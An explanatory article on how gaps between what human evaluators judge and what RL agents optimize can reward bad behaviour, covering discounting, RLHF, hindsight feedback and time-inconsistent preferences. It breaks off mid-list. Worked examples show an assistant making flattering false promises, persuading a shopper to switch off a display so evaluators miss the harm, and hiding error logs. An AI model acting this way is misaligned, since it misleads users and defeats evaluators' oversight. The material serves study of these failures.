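# Mismatched time horizons between what evaluators judge and what agents optimize

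## Reward, discounting and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. A designer can write the scoring rule for chess by hand, but nobody knows how to write one for a task such as giving good advice. For such tasks, developers rely on an evaluator, a person or another model whose judgments train or grade the agent. An evaluator can weigh only the consequences that are already visible or that it manages to foresee, so each judgment covers a limited period, as does the agent's training objective. If the two periods differ, or if both end before consequences that matter, training can reward the wrong behavior.

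### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a shopper asks the assistant on a shop's website about a laptop for editing video on train journeys, then returns over the following weeks with questions about accessories, settings and eventually the battery. The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov decision process, which divides it into time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here, each step is one exchange of messages.

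At each step, the assistant faces a *state*, which consists of the conversation so far, the stock list, and anything else that affects what comes next. It takes an *action*, which is its next message, such as a question about budget, a recommendation, or an admission that the maker gives no battery figure for video editing. The shopper's reply produces a new state, and the assistant receives a *reward* rₜ, a single number. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Real shoppers routinely violate this assumption because they don't type in much of what matters, such as the length of their train journey.

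A *policy* is the agent's rule for how likely it is to take each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that actions leading to higher total reward become more likely. An *episode* is one complete run, after which everything resets. In the shop, an episode could be a shopper's entire dealings with the assistant, one conversation, or a single reply. The designer decides which, and the choice matters because whatever happens after an episode ends adds nothing to its total reward.

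### The return and the discount factor

The total that the agent maximizes is the *return*. It is usually a sum in which later rewards shrink:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Because outcomes are uncertain, training aims to maximize the average return.

Suppose the assistant can answer the shopper's first question in two ways. It can promise that the battery lasts all day, which pleases the shopper and earns +1 immediately. But the battery dies after three hours of editing, and twenty steps later the shopper comes back furious, for a reward of −3. Or the assistant can admit that the maker publishes no battery-life figure, which earns +0.5 and has no later effect. The promise has a return of 1 − 3γ²⁰, and the admission has a return of 0.5 for any γ.

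| γ | Weight of a reward 20 steps later | 1/(1−γ) | Return of the promise | Return of the admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 step | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 10 steps | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 100 steps | −1.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | −2.00 | 0.50 |

The shopper's reactions are the same in every row, but the better answer changes at a γ of about 0.914. With γ = 0, the agent is *myopic*, meaning that only the reward for the current step counts. Some safety researchers choose this setting on purpose. With γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late it arrives. This works if episodes end, but otherwise the sum of rewards can grow without limit, which makes it hard to compare two policies that both keep receiving rewards forever.

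The third column gives the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), a common rule of thumb for roughly how many steps of reward count. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. The rule is only a rough guide, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight. The cutoff is partly a matter of taste, and *SP3O* (2026), an algorithm that learns from preferences between stretches of behavior, defines its effective horizon as C₀/(1−γ), where C₀ is an adjustable constant.

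A value of γ also means little unless one knows how long a step lasts. Knox and Stone (2014) observed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that γ rarely falls below 0.9 when programmers write the reward function themselves. They also cite a project that used a γ of 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away then has a weight of about 0.134, and the effective horizon is only half a second. In the shop, with one step per exchange, the same γ would give an effective horizon of a hundred exchanges, which might span years.

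Designers can instead set a fixed cut-off, a number of steps H after which nothing counts. They normally count every reward up to that point in full, and the lecture notes in MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* usually set γ to 1 in this case. A cut-off at 10 steps leaves out the furious shopper's complaint, while a cut-off at 30 counts it at its full −3. Gradual discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero, so a large enough harm can still change the agent's choice. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of −30 at step 20 would make the promise the worse choice.

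A cut-off and a constant discount factor γ also differ in how the agent behaves as time runs out. Under a cut-off, the best action depends on how many steps remain. At the last step, the assistant gains nothing from asking a clarifying question that would only help one exchange later. An open-ended task with a constant γ has no last step, and a reward a given number of steps ahead is discounted by the same amount wherever the agent is in the task. If the weights on future rewards shrink at a changing rate instead, the agent can end up abandoning its own plans. Many systems discount rewards within episodes that also end, so their *optimization horizon*, which is how far ahead rewards count in the agent's objective, depends on both γ and the end of the episode.

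### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives rewards like the +1 and the −3 from human comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one consistently. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games.

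Their evaluators watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. The researchers then trained a *reward model*, a neural network that assigns a number to every step, to predict these choices. If the numbers in two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, the model's probability that an evaluator prefers the first clip is e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂). Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximize the predicted reward, and the evaluators kept comparing new clips of the agent's behavior. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

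Christiano and colleagues deliberately showed evaluators only short clips, and instructed them to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They found longer clips more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and tried to use the shortest length at which evaluators no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, while the policy trained with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Robot clips lasted 15 to 60 steps, while the effective horizon was about 200.

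The gap caused no obvious problems in those tasks. The reward model scores single steps and the learning algorithm adds up the scores, so the algorithm can still learn to avoid an action that looks fine in one clip but causes a crash ten steps later, provided that evaluators mark down the crash when it appears in another clip. The method depends on the quality of a long run being roughly the sum of moments that an evaluator can judge in isolation. This is a reasonable assumption for staying upright or overtaking cars, but much less so for giving advice about laptops.

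Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, brought the method to general-purpose assistants. They started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text, and produced a family of models named InstructGPT in three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
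2. **Comparisons and a reward model.** For each of some 33,000 prompts the developers drew on an evaluator's ranking of several responses, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, and the difference between the numbers for two responses gives the odds that an evaluator would prefer one to the other.
3. **Policy training.** The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. A penalty holds the policy close to the model from the demonstration stage. This ran for 256,000 episodes.

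InstructGPT was built to produce outputs that evaluators prefer, and they preferred the largest model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

In this process, human evaluators see a prompt and a handful of responses, which they compare before anyone has acted on them. They usually don't know the person who wrote the prompt and have to guess what that person wanted. During policy training, a reward model fitted to those comparisons predicts how evaluators would judge new responses, and it does this hundreds of thousands of times without anyone checking. Developers can collect new comparisons from the improved policy and repeat the process, but evaluators still make them before anyone has acted on the responses.

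Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues had evaluators mark outputs as potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They replaced it with narrower criteria, such as whether a response contained sexual or violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Evaluators can check most of these by reading the response, but the criteria don't measure whether it later harms somebody.

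Each episode in this design consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the usual arrangement, together with γ = 1. In principle γ = 1 is the most far-sighted setting, but in a one-response episode it only makes the algorithm treat all the words of the response as parts of a single action. The optimization horizon ends with the last word of the response, so it excludes both the shopper's next message and the complaint twenty exchanges later.

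Companies also ask the people who use their products to choose between two responses or click a thumbs-up button. A shopper who asks for advice on a laptop knows what the laptop is for, but the button appears under the reply, so the shopper typically rates the advice before using the laptop. Lambert notes that this feedback usually concerns only the final turn of a conversation.

The 2026 training recipes that Lambert describes have many more stages than InstructGPT's and include automatic checks of answers in fields like mathematics. Treating a single response as an episode is common, but developers can also model a conversation of many turns as one longer episode.

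### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and timing

A reward model remains a stand-in for what developers want, however they arrange the stages. *Reward hacking* is getting high reward through behavior the designer did not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trace it to a mismatch between the designer's intentions and the specified reward. Christiano and colleagues saw a harmless case in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to clips from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

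*Goodhart's law* is the general form of the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect by using a fixed reward model in place of human evaluators, so that they could compute the true score. They trained a second reward model on the first one's judgments, then tracked the first model's score while optimizing against the second. Optimizing too hard against the second model, an imperfect copy of the first, can lower the first model's score.

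Advice can please someone immediately and harm them later, so a measure of immediate satisfaction can reward bad advice. Suppose an evaluator compares the shop assistant's two answers, one promising an all-day battery and the other admitting that nobody has published a figure. The promise sounds confident and helpful, the admission sounds unhelpful, and the evaluator can't see how long the battery will last. If the evaluator prefers the promise, the reward model learns to score such promises highly and the policy learns to make them. The battery lets the shopper down weeks later, when the evaluator's judgment is already in the training data. *RLHS* (2025) criticizes the way companies train advice chatbots because the feedback records immediate satisfaction and leaves out whether the decision went on to meet the user's preferences. A chatbot can then raise its score by raising the shopper's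 expectations, regardless of how good the laptop is.

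## What a mismatch of time horizons is

Suppose each step now lasts a week, and the shopper asks whether a cheaper laptop would also work for editing video. If the assistant says it would work well, the shopper is pleased and week 0 is worth +3, but the laptop takes all night to export a video, so each of the next five weeks is worth −1. If the assistant honestly says the cheaper laptop will be slow, the shopper buys nothing and every week is worth 0.

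Over all six weeks, the pleasing advice totals 3 − 5 = −2, so the honest advice is better. An evaluator who sees only weeks 0 to 2 gets 3 − 1 − 1 = +1 and prefers the pleasing advice. For an agent that maximizes a discounted sum, the pleasing advice scores 3 − (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵), which is positive when γ is below about 0.834 and negative above it. All three calculations use the same weekly figures and differ only in how much each week counts.

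### Three time weightings

A *time weighting* states how much an outcome counts, depending on when it occurs. If uₜ stands for how good or bad step t turns out to be, training involves three weightings:

- What matters is Σ wₜuₜ. In the example, every w is 1.
- What the evaluator judges is Σ jₜuₜ. For the evaluator who sees weeks 0 to 2, j is 1 in those weeks and 0 afterwards.
- What the agent optimizes is Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the evaluator's verdict at step t.

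A *horizon mismatch* is a difference between any of these, either in how far they reach or in how they weight the steps within reach. The agent's sum contains verdicts, not outcomes. If each verdict is accurate for its own week, the agent in effect weights the outcomes by γᵗ. Otherwise, raising γ gives more weight to future verdicts, which helps the shopper only to the extent that those verdicts track how well the laptop works.

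Knox and Stone make a related distinction between the trainer's task objective and the agent's learning objective, and stress that an agent can maximize the learning objective while doing badly at the task. Designers choose the discount factor γ, often for reasons unrelated to the task. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) warns that anyone who uses discounting to keep an infinite sum finite should check that discounting is appropriate at all.

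Someone also has to decide what matters and how much. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences that neglects longer-term consequences. Denton, Davani and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing and over what horizon. This is partly a moral question, since what users want in the moment may conflict with what is good for them, and cultures differ on what well-being is. Weighting the six weeks equally is an assumption here, and a shopper with only one video to finish might reasonably choose other weights.

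Designers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose. *POMRL* (2022) distinguishes the discount factor for evaluating a policy, γ, from a smaller "guidance" discount factor for finding one, which I'll write as g here only in the formula below. The reason for using a smaller g is that an agent planning with an inaccurate model of the world makes larger errors the further ahead it plans. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a bound, due to Jiang and colleagues, on how much the agent can lose:

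loss ≤ R(γ − g) / ((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + 2Rε / (1 − g)²

R is the largest reward per step, and ε is an error term roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100R. With little data, for example ε = 0.01, planning with g = 0.99 gives a bound of 200R, which guarantees nothing, while g = 0.9 gives 92R. With a hundred times more data, ε falls to about 0.001, and g = 0.99 gives the lower bound, 20R compared with about 90R for g = 0.9. These are worst cases, but the experiments in the 2018 paper show the same pattern. Intermediate values of g do best, and the best value rises as the model becomes more accurate.

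### How far a verdict looks, how it weights, and when it comes

"Short-sighted feedback" can mean that the evaluator ignores later weeks, weights them oddly, or answers too early. These faults often occur together, but they need different fixes.

The *judging window* is the period whose consequences an evaluator has seen or counts when giving a verdict. In the example, the pleasing advice scores +3 with a one-week window and loses 1 point for each additional week. The two answers tie at four weeks, and an evaluator prefers the honest one only if the window is at least five weeks. Lengthening the window from one week to three therefore does not change which answer the evaluator prefers.

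An agent's choice can reverse twice as it looks further ahead. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small decision problem in which the agent takes the left branch at very low and very high values of γ, and the right branch in between. The same happens in the advice example if the maker replaces the slow laptop with a better one, worth +3 in week 30. The pleasing advice then wins at γ = 0.8, loses at 0.9 and wins again at 0.99.

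An evaluator can also see everything and weight it badly. *Alignment in Time* (2026) cites psychological evidence that people who judge an experience afterwards rely heavily on its most intense moment and its ending. Suppose an evaluator averages the two. The pleasing advice peaks at +3 and ends at −1, so it scores +1 and beats the honest advice, even though the evaluator has watched all six weeks. Christiano and colleagues' reward model gives every moment of a video clip equal weight, which they say assumes that evaluators don't care when in the clip something happens. They add that it would also be reasonable to infer the evaluators' own discounting.

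Feedback also differs in timing. *Foresight feedback* comes before the consequences are known and relies on the evaluator's prediction of them, while *hindsight feedback* comes after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences. Feedback given late can still cover a short window. If someone asks the shopper in week 5 whether the assistant was polite in week 0, the answer is given in hindsight but doesn't take the laptop into account.

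*RLHS* treats hindsight as the number of steps N that the evaluator sees after the interaction. Ordinary RLHF is the case N = 0. The paper's theorem assumes an evaluator who usually picks the better option, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. As N grows, this evaluator's choices come arbitrarily close to those of an evaluator who sees the entire future, and the error in comparing two policies shrinks exponentially. But a short window can still give the wrong answer, as three weeks does for the laptop.

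### Four combinations of window and horizon

The judging window and the optimization horizon can each be short or long, which gives four combinations.

| | Short optimization horizon | Long optimization horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Short judging window** | The agent pleases now, and later harm never counts. | The agent collects good verdicts over time, sometimes by hiding harm. |
| **Long judging window** | The agent depends on the evaluator's foresight and can gain by looking promising. | Feedback is slow and learning is hard, and harm can still fall beyond both limits. |

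With a short window and a short horizon, the pleasing advice scores +3 and wins. Chat assistants that learn from ratings of single replies are in this position. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that companies make the problem worse by measuring retention. It describes a widely reported case in which an assistant kept encouraging a user's sense of progress and urgency over days, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. The case shows how harm can build up across replies, though not how common such harm is.

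Lengthening the agent's horizon while keeping the evaluator's window short can fix the mismatch, as it did with the short clips that Christiano and colleagues used. If the evaluator gives +3 in week 0 and −1 in each of the five later weeks, an agent with γ = 1 adds these up to −2 and gives the honest advice.

But the agent maximizes the sum of future verdicts, and it may find an easier way to raise them. Suppose it can also persuade the shopper in week 0 to switch off the display that shows how long exports take. This is a nuisance, so the first verdict drops from +3 to +2. In the following weeks the shopper doesn't complain and the evaluator gives 0, although the slow exports still make the shopper worse off by 1 each week. The verdicts sum to +2, while the outcomes are still at least as bad as −2. The agent gives only the pleasing advice when γ is below about 0.51, and also hides the display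 when γ is higher. It doesn't choose the honest advice at any γ, because the verdicts for that advice sum to 0.

Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of behavior multi-step reward hacking. It requires at least two steps that earn the high return only in combination. The researchers point out that early steps can make later evaluations unreliable. In the example, the agent accepts a worse verdict in week 0 for a later gain, which a myopic agent has no incentive to do.

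Platforms have already lengthened the time horizon of their recommender systems without fixing what they measure. Denton and colleagues recount that early systems optimized for clicks and likes, and that platforms later moved toward long-term value. But platforms mostly measured that value by continued use, which can rise along with addiction.

In the reverse combination, the evaluator looks far ahead and the agent doesn't. An evaluator who counts all six weeks gives the pleasing advice −2 immediately, so even an agent with γ = 0 learns to be honest. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) supports the general idea in a setting without human evaluators. Its method learns a replacement reward that helps an agent with a short planning horizon do better on the long-run total. In one task, ordinary training failed once γ rose above 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. At 0.99, the replacement reward raised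 the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. The replacement was harder to learn at lower γ, as expected, since the reward has to reflect more of the future when the agent's horizon is shorter. A human evaluator would have to foresee those later effects. The agent can gain by making a bad action look promising, and it won't learn a good plan if the evaluator can't see why the plan is good.

A long evaluation window with a long agent horizon may be best for six weeks of laptop use, but waiting for consequences delays training, and planning far ahead requires good data. If the window and horizon both end at week 5, neither the evaluator nor the agent accounts for a battery fire in week 40, however well they agree.

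### When the agent's losses stop before everyone else's

In the laptop example, the cut-off is fixed in advance, but an agent's own actions can also end its rewards. A trading program can go bankrupt, or an annoyed user can close the chat. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this with a *survival bandit*. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, each with a random reward. The survival version adds a budget b, which rises and falls with the rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more.

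The agent therefore never loses more than its remaining budget, b. An outcome with true reward R counts as max(−b, R) in the agent's objective, so a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10 if only 10 is left. This is *limited liability*, the same protection that shareholders have when a company fails. The person the agent acts for may still bear the other 90.

The example is an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one. The last column shows each action's expected reward under the agent's objective when the budget is 10 and one round remains.

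| Action | Possible rewards | True expected reward | Agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best, but the agent chooses the extreme one. With a budget of 10, the agent loses 10 in either bad outcome, and the extreme answer leads to a bad outcome only half as often as the moderate one. By the same arithmetic, with one round left, the agent chooses the moderate answer only if the budget exceeds 50.

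Punishing the disaster more severely does not deter the agent. Changing the −100 to −1,000 lowers the true expected reward of the extreme answer to −40.5, but the agent's figure stays at 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must instead reward outcomes that the harmful action cannot produce. Here, only asking for detail leads to a neutral reaction, so a bonus of more than 8 for neutral reactions makes the agent ask. This prevents the disaster, but the agent no longer gives the more useful moderate answer.

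This conclusion depends on the cap on losses. The problem disappears if the designer can record the full −100 as the agent's final reward. The analysis applies when feedback stops with the interaction, such as when a user leaves and nobody records the harm the bad answer caused them afterwards.

Lengthening the agent's horizon also helps, because an agent that loses the user forfeits every later round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how many extra rounds are needed before a safer action becomes the better choice. The number is roughly proportional to the value the agent can expect from its current position, divided by the *survival gap*, which is the difference between the two actions' chances of keeping the agent going. The derivation is approximate, so the estimate indicates a scale rather than an exact threshold.

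In the example, asking for detail always keeps the user, while the extreme answer loses the user 5% of the time, so the survival gap is 0.05. If a later round is worth about 7, each extra round adds 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 in favor of asking. The extreme answer starts with a lead of 8, so asking needs about 23 rounds to catch up. The true number is larger because a successful extreme answer also doubles the budget to 20 and spares the agent many rounds of cautious questions. In the policies Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stopped taking the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds. If the disaster were half as likely, the required horizon would roughly double, so rare disasters are especially hard to prevent by lengthening the horizon.

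They also tried a similar choice on language models of the time. Each model started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a golden coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds, the golden coin is the better first choice, with an expected final wealth of about $6.88 against $6.50, because a player with $1 can't lose $10. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose it when told to reason as much as they needed. They chose silver in the ten-round game, and also in the three-round game when told to reason little. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, and it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more likely to exploit limited liability.

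### Neighboring problems

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes how hard this becomes when a language model takes many actions and receives one score at the end, since the score doesn't show which choice mattered. Human reaction time causes a small version of the problem, which Knox and Stone handle by spreading each reward over several recent actions. Solving credit assignment perfectly would not fix a horizon mismatch, because the learning algorithm would only find the best policy for the wrong weights more reliably.

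Evaluators can also lack information about the present. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can discard its error messages, so an evaluator who sees an empty log can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the agent hid an error. A complete log would show which happened, but even a complete log from week 0 can't contain the exports of week 4. The assistant that hides the export display combines the two problems, because it plans to deprive the evaluator of information later.

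In AI, "time horizon" can also mean the length of task a system can complete, usually measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is separate from the horizon used in training. A system whose training rewarded each step separately might work on a program for a day, and one trained with γ = 1 might be unable to finish an hour's work. Task length still affects evaluation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that people can't review every action in advance when an agent runs unattended for a long time.

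*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses "objective mismatch" for the gaps between what a reward model learns, what the policy optimizes and what developers test. One example is a chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program. Anyone who knows the term can spot this mistake by reading the reply, so a longer evaluation period would not help.

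### An evaluator who sees one step but forecasts well

The judging window covers what the evaluator has seen and any consequences the evaluator predicts and includes in the score. Suppose an evaluator reads the pleasing advice in week 0 and sees nothing that follows, but knows the laptop well and gives the advice −2, which is exactly right. If the window covered only what the evaluator had seen, it would be one week long, and this score would count as a mismatch under the definition.

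We can test whether a verdict takes the later weeks into account by changing something about those weeks that the evaluator can anticipate. If the evaluator learns that the cheaper laptop exports quickly after all, the verdict should rise from −2 to +3, whereas an evaluator who ignores the later weeks gives +3 in both cases. By this test, the good forecaster has a six-week window. A myopic agent can learn the honest advice from its verdicts, but a patient agent that adds up forecasts from successive weeks may count the same consequences several times.

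A forecast also depends on what the agent will do next. After one slow week, the assistant might help the shopper return the laptop, for a total of +2, or it might keep offering reassurance, for a total of −2. Two competent evaluators with the same window can therefore disagree because they expect the assistant to do different things next. *SP3O* models people as comparing two clips of behavior by the reward within each clip plus an estimate of what will follow if the agent continues to behave as it does now. Estimating what would follow if the agent behaved perfectly from then on would instead require evaluators to know what perfect behavior is.

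A forecast can also be wrong. An evaluator who considers all six weeks but mistakenly believes the laptop is fast gives +3, the same score as one who ignores everything after week 0. Asking evaluators to write down what they expect in each week would distinguish the two. The mistaken evaluator needs better information about the laptop, and the other needs to consider the later weeks.

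## Combining objectives that discount time differently

An evaluator can approve a plan in March and overrule it in April without learning anything new, because they give April more weight once it arrives. Combining several people's judgments can produce the same reversal, even if each person would have kept the plan. Economists have explained why, and their results also apply to agents that learn from human judgments.

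### Why a constant discount factor keeps plans stable

The discounted sum goes back to a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure the satisfaction people get from income, and used their choices over time to do so. He multiplied satisfaction at time t by e^(−πt), where π is a constant rate. This equals γᵗ with γ = e^(−π). Under this formula, someone who finds €1,000 today as good as €1,100 in a year also finds €1,000 in five years as good as €1,100 in six.

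Samuelson's formula describes a person who plans all of a period's spending at its start. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether that person would keep to the plan. Suppose someone in 1956 divides their spending between 1957 and 1958, and let d(t) be the weight they give to anything t years away. The two years have weights d(1) and d(2) in 1956, and d(0) and d(1) once 1957 arrives. The plan is sure to remain best only if the ratio of the weights hasn't changed, so d(2)/d(1) must equal d(1)/d(0). The same condition applies to every later pair of years, and if d(0) = 1, the only weights that satisfy it are d(t) = γᵗ.

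Exponential discounting has *time consistency*, meaning that a plan preferred today is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out. With any other weights that depend on distance from the present, the preference between some pair of plans will reverse as time passes, although many everyday choices won't be affected. A planning window that always reaches three weeks ahead causes such reversals because each new week brings another one into view, whereas a fixed end date doesn't because it stays in place.

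In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Koopmans derived impatience from general postulates instead of assuming it. One postulate, stationarity, requires that the ranking of two futures stay the same when the same period is added before both. In Jackson and Yariv's version, from *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), continuous preferences that satisfy stationarity and a related independence condition must take the form of a discounted sum with a single discount factor γ.

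An evaluator might multiply every delayed reward by 0.7, however long the delay. Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, they compare 100 with 77 and take the 100. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31, they compare 70 with 77 and plan to wait for the 110. But when day 30 comes, they are again comparing 100 with 77, so they take the 100 instead of waiting as planned.

Economists call this pattern *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. Its weights are 1, βγ, βγ² and so on, here with β = 0.7 and γ = 1. *Hyperbolic discounting* instead weights a reward at delay t by the smooth curve 1/(1 + kt). Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the same 100-or-110 choice with k = 1 in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The 100 is worth more when it is available today (100 against 55), but the 110 is worth more when the choice is a month ahead (about 3.4 against 3.2).

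*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioral research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. Jackson and Yariv call the evidence mixed because many people choose consistently in simple laboratory tasks.

Non-exponential weights also don't fully determine what the agent will do. In Skalse and Abate's example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent joins and then goes home, while a *sophisticated*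 agent foresees this and never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three agents behave the same way.

### What to learn from an evaluator who changes their mind

Suppose an agent manages money for the evaluator who plans to wait for 110 but takes 100 on the day. The agent could learn from the plan made a month earlier, which favors 110, or from the choice on day 30, which favors 100. It could also learn from the evaluator's regret on day 31, which presumably favors 110 as well.

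Choices are the easiest evidence of preferences to record, but also the easiest to misread. Evans and colleagues describe a person, Alice, who sets off toward a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. A program that assumes near-optimal choices must either conclude that she prefers donuts or attribute her odd route to random error. Their program also allows for Alice being a naive planner. It then infers from her setting off toward the café that she values it more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them on the way.

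The program also received three episodes in which a person went to the donut shop twice and the café once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, whereas a version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% (±7 points) chose the café. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason as the program did, but it counts against the idea that they simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

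When 120 participants had evidence that the person liked the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation for the detour. In a separate experiment without that background, participants more often suggested that the person didn't know about a nearer donut shop or liked the second one better. An agent therefore needs information about what the evaluator believed to distinguish temptation from ignorance.

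Even unlimited observation of an evaluator's choices may not show an agent that discounts differently how to act on their behalf. Suppose an evaluator gives the next step half the weight of the present and turns down an errand for a treat worth 1 now. The errand might be worth −1 now and 3 at the next step, or 0.5 now and nothing later. The evaluator values it at 0.5 either way, so they behave identically in both cases. An agent planning for them with γ = 0.9 would value the errand at 1.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. It would prefer the errand to the treat only in the first case, and the evaluator's behavior doesn't reveal which case holds.

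Skalse and Abate prove a limit on inferring a person's reward function from their behavior. Suppose the learner wants to plan with a different weight for the next step than the person uses. In nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, some other reward function then explains the behavior equally well but recommends something different. This is also true for people who use exponential weights. Assumptions about which rewards are plausible can still rule out some of the alternatives, as can watching the person in several environments.

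Strotz would have trusted the plan, at least for dates far enough away. He thought people were as well placed as anyone to divide their own resources between distant years, but he worried about decisions that involve an immediate satisfaction. This suggests that the agent should ask about days 30 and 31 well before either arrives. Evans and colleagues take a similar position when they infer what a person values before discounting is applied. But the earlier self who makes the plan doesn't have to do the waiting, and Strotz himself described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", whose earlier and later selves can disagree about which choice is better.

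Regret has the opposite bias. Strotz notes that the weight of a date could drop to zero once it has passed. Someone who has just exercised would then count the benefit of 30 and none of the effort, so they would be glad they went even if the effort had been 40, more than the benefit. In the money example, the plan and the regret both favor 110, which is some reason to prefer 110 to what the person chose. When the plan and the regret differ, the designer has to decide which judgment counts, because the behavior doesn't settle it.

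### How two consistent objectives make a procrastinator

An agent can also become time-inconsistent even when every objective it serves is consistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the discounted rewards from play and work.

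| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent prefers to play. For tomorrow, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work, and the gap widens for later days. But when tomorrow arrives, the values are 0.5 and 0.3 again, and the agent plays. This happens every day, so the agent ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the worst of the four.

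Even a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own future choices, plays today unless it can tie tomorrow's choice to today's. Whatever it expects to do from tomorrow on, playing today adds 0.5 and working today adds 0.3.

Pitis proves that no method of combining objectives avoids this kind of trouble if it meets all of the following premises:

- *Expected utility.* Each objective, and the combination, ranks uncertain futures by their average value. This follows from standard axioms, such as that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order.
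- *Dynamic consistency.* If one way of continuing after an action is better today, it is still better after the action.
- *Pareto indifference.* If two futures are equally good by every objective, they are equally good for the combination.
- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for any set of objectives that satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency, including objectives with different discount factors.
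- *Sensitivity.* Every objective can make a difference to the combined ranking.

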